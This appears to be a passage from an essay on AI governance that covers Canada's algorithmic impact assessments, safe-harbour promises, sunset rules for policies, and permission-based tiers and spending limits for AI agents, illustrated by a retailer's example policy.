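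Compliance started slowly. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites a newspaper report that departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board itself. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) reports 22 by August 2024, nearly half of them from the immigration department. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 409 systems in the federal AI register. Departments use 86% of those systems internally, and the directive covers only systems that help make administrative decisions, so dividing 22 by 409 wouldn't give a compliance rate.

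Benoit Deshaies, an official who helps run the process, told Kaye that the assessments had improved but still varied in quality. Departments don't have to consult his team, and IT staff with little background in law or human rights often completed the early assessments. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* includes an assessment of a model that helps manage a backlog of benefit claims. The model scored 30 points, which put it in Level I, so it needed neither an expert review nor a notice to claimants. That may well be the right level, but the score rests on the department's own answers.

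A questionnaire can also miss a harm because nobody wrote a good question about it. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Tamura and colleagues (2026) compared the assessment of a system that sorts visa applications with applicants' Reddit posts. Applicants described long, unexplained waits as a serious harm, and the researchers argue that the assessment did not adequately capture this. People who post there are probably more frustrated than most applicants, but delay is an obvious risk in a system that decides how to route files.

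Disputes about scope can keep a tool out of the process. The same paper describes a controversy over Chinook, software that summarizes visa files for officers. The immigration department says Chinook is an Excel-based tool that makes no decisions and is not AI. But the directive's definition included any technology that assists an official's judgment, so calling a tool a spreadsheet would not settle whether it needed an assessment.

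None of this proves that departments slant their answers to get a lower level. A review in the Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments* found that officials often carry out other kinds of impact assessment minimally, which makes some slanting plausible. To find out, the government could have independent experts answer the same questions about a sample of systems and count how many get a different level.

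The published scores have already helped outsiders. Will Tao, an immigration lawyer who has criticized the process, learned from a document attached to one assessment that travel history and country of origin affected how the software categorized applicants. He could not have challenged this if an official had rated the system by private judgment.

Departments needed more than a score, though. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told a parliamentary committee that people had looked for "the bar that they'd need to meet" and that nobody had developed one, according to openparliament.ca. A level establishes that an expert must review the system, but not how good the system has to be, so a cautious manager still has to guess what an auditor will accept.

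### A promise not to punish a reasonable judgment

Regulators can reduce the fear directly by promising not to penalize a reasonable decision that turns out badly. The OCC did this when it told community banks that it would not criticize them solely for how often they validate models. There seem to be no figures yet on whether those banks now validate less.

American company law has a much older version. Under the business judgment rule, courts generally don't second-guess directors who were informed, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest. The rule lets boards take risks, but it also gives them a reason to make their preparation visible. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court found in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* that directors had approved the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting without properly informing themselves. Boards responded by routinely buying written opinions from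 banks that a sale price was fair, and critics have long complained that many of these opinions add little.

A company can make a similar promise to its own managers. Suppose the company in the invented example of the operations manager cuts the manager's penalty for an incident after a waiver from 100 points to 10, the same as after a review. For the delivery tool, the manager's expected loss is now 0.1 if they waive the review and 0.58 if they order it, so they correctly waive it. For the applicant screener, the expected loss is 1.0 either way, so the manager has no reason to order a review that the company badly needs. The promise should therefore cover only waivers that a sensible reviewer could have granted, with the reasons written down beforehand.

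A regulator's assurance also binds only that regulator. A bank that relies on the OCC's assurance can still face a civil jury or new officials with different views.

### Expiry dates and measured harm

If a rule lapses on a set date, somebody has to justify keeping it rather than justify removing it. Colorado applied this idea to state agencies in 1976 with the first general sunset law, which closed them on a fixed date unless legislators renewed them. About 35 states followed within five years. Several later repealed or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and led to few closures.

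A company could easily repeat this by renewing every rule each year without reading it. It could also let a useful safeguard lapse because the person responsible had left. Both are less likely if few rules expire at once and each renewal depends on evidence of what the rule caught. For a human check on the cleaning assistant's answers, that evidence could be how many planted errors the reviewers found.

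The evidence should include random samples, not only incidents that teams report themselves. If a team can get rid of an annoying rule by showing that it had no incidents, it has a reason not to report any. The retailer could randomly select 200 of the assistant's answers every quarter and have a chemist mark the dangerous ones.

Approvals should expire, as rules should, because a tool can change after review. Cyber Essentials certificates already expire, but expiry dates for a company's internal AI rules are still a proposal.

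### Controls that grow with an agent's powers

AI agents make fixed tiers harder to maintain, because a small change in what an agent can access may change its risk completely. Lanzolla and colleagues propose choosing controls based on whether a system keeps learning after launch and how far its decisions spread.

| | Decisions stay within one task | Decisions affect many functions or firms |
|---|---|---|
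| Fixed after launch | Tests and clear rules before launch, then monitoring | The same, plus a map of which other systems an error could reach |
| Keeps learning | The same as for a fixed system, plus regular audits of results | All of these |

Reach is a useful addition to most risk ratings. Learning is a less reliable guide to risk, because an agent can be dangerous without it. The retailer's refund agent probably runs on a model that doesn't change between updates, so it would count as fixed, but it can still give away money all night. The article does warn that agents which act on their own can spread errors from one system to another.

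Official proposals, such as the EDPS's advice on automated decisions and the OCC's November framework, put more weight on consequences and human control. These ideas are sensible, but nobody seems to have compared the losses of companies that follow them with those of companies that don't.

One practical advantage of tiering agents is that software can enforce the tiers. A team can wrongly describe a hiring tool as low-risk on a form, but an agent without access to the payment system can't issue a refund, however the team classifies it. The company can therefore define tiers by permissions, which an auditor can check in minutes: reading data, drafting something for a person to send, taking an action that staff can reverse, and taking one they can't.

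However, limits on single actions are not enough. An agent that can pay up to $100 without approval could issue 1,000 refunds of $99 in a day. It also needs a limit on its daily total, and the company has to consider the combined powers of agents that can give each other instructions.

### The retailer's new policy

The retailer could combine most of these designs. At minimum, every AI use would go on one list that records a named owner, whether the use helps decide something important about a person, and whether it can spend money or take other actions on its own. Unknowns would count as yes. New uses would start in the high tier unless they were on the pre-approved list. One of the three reviewers, who doesn't work for the team that wants the tool, would decide whether to move a use to a lower tier, and internal auditors would re-check ten randomly chosen ratings a year.

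| Use | Tier | Controls above the floor | Approval ends | How the retailer measures harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting summaries | Low, from the pre-approved list | No recording of confidential meetings | After two years, or if managers start using summaries to judge staff | Compares 20 summaries a quarter with recordings |
| Applicant screening | High | Tests for unequal error rates, a person makes every rejection, an executive signs off | After one year, or when the vendor changes the model | Experts reassess a random sample of rejected applicants without seeing the scores |
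| Refunds up to $100 | Middle, after a reviewer accepted the team's case | A daily limit on total refunds, random checks of 10% | After six months, or when the agent gains any new access | Estimates wrongly paid money from the random checks |
| Refunds over $100 | High | A person approves each one | The same | Plants false claims and counts how many get through |

The numbers are starting points, and the retailer should change them as results come in. If the random checks find almost no false refunds for a year, it could check 5% instead.

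Suppose a customer then steals $3,000 through small refunds. The manager can produce the reviewer's reasons for choosing the middle tier, the daily limit that kept the loss to $3,000, and a year of random checks. These defend the decision better than a completed 30-question form would, though an angry boss might disagree. If the retailer can't adopt the whole policy at once, it should start with the floor and the independent reviewer, which have the best supporting evidence, although that evidence is about computer security and factory pollution.
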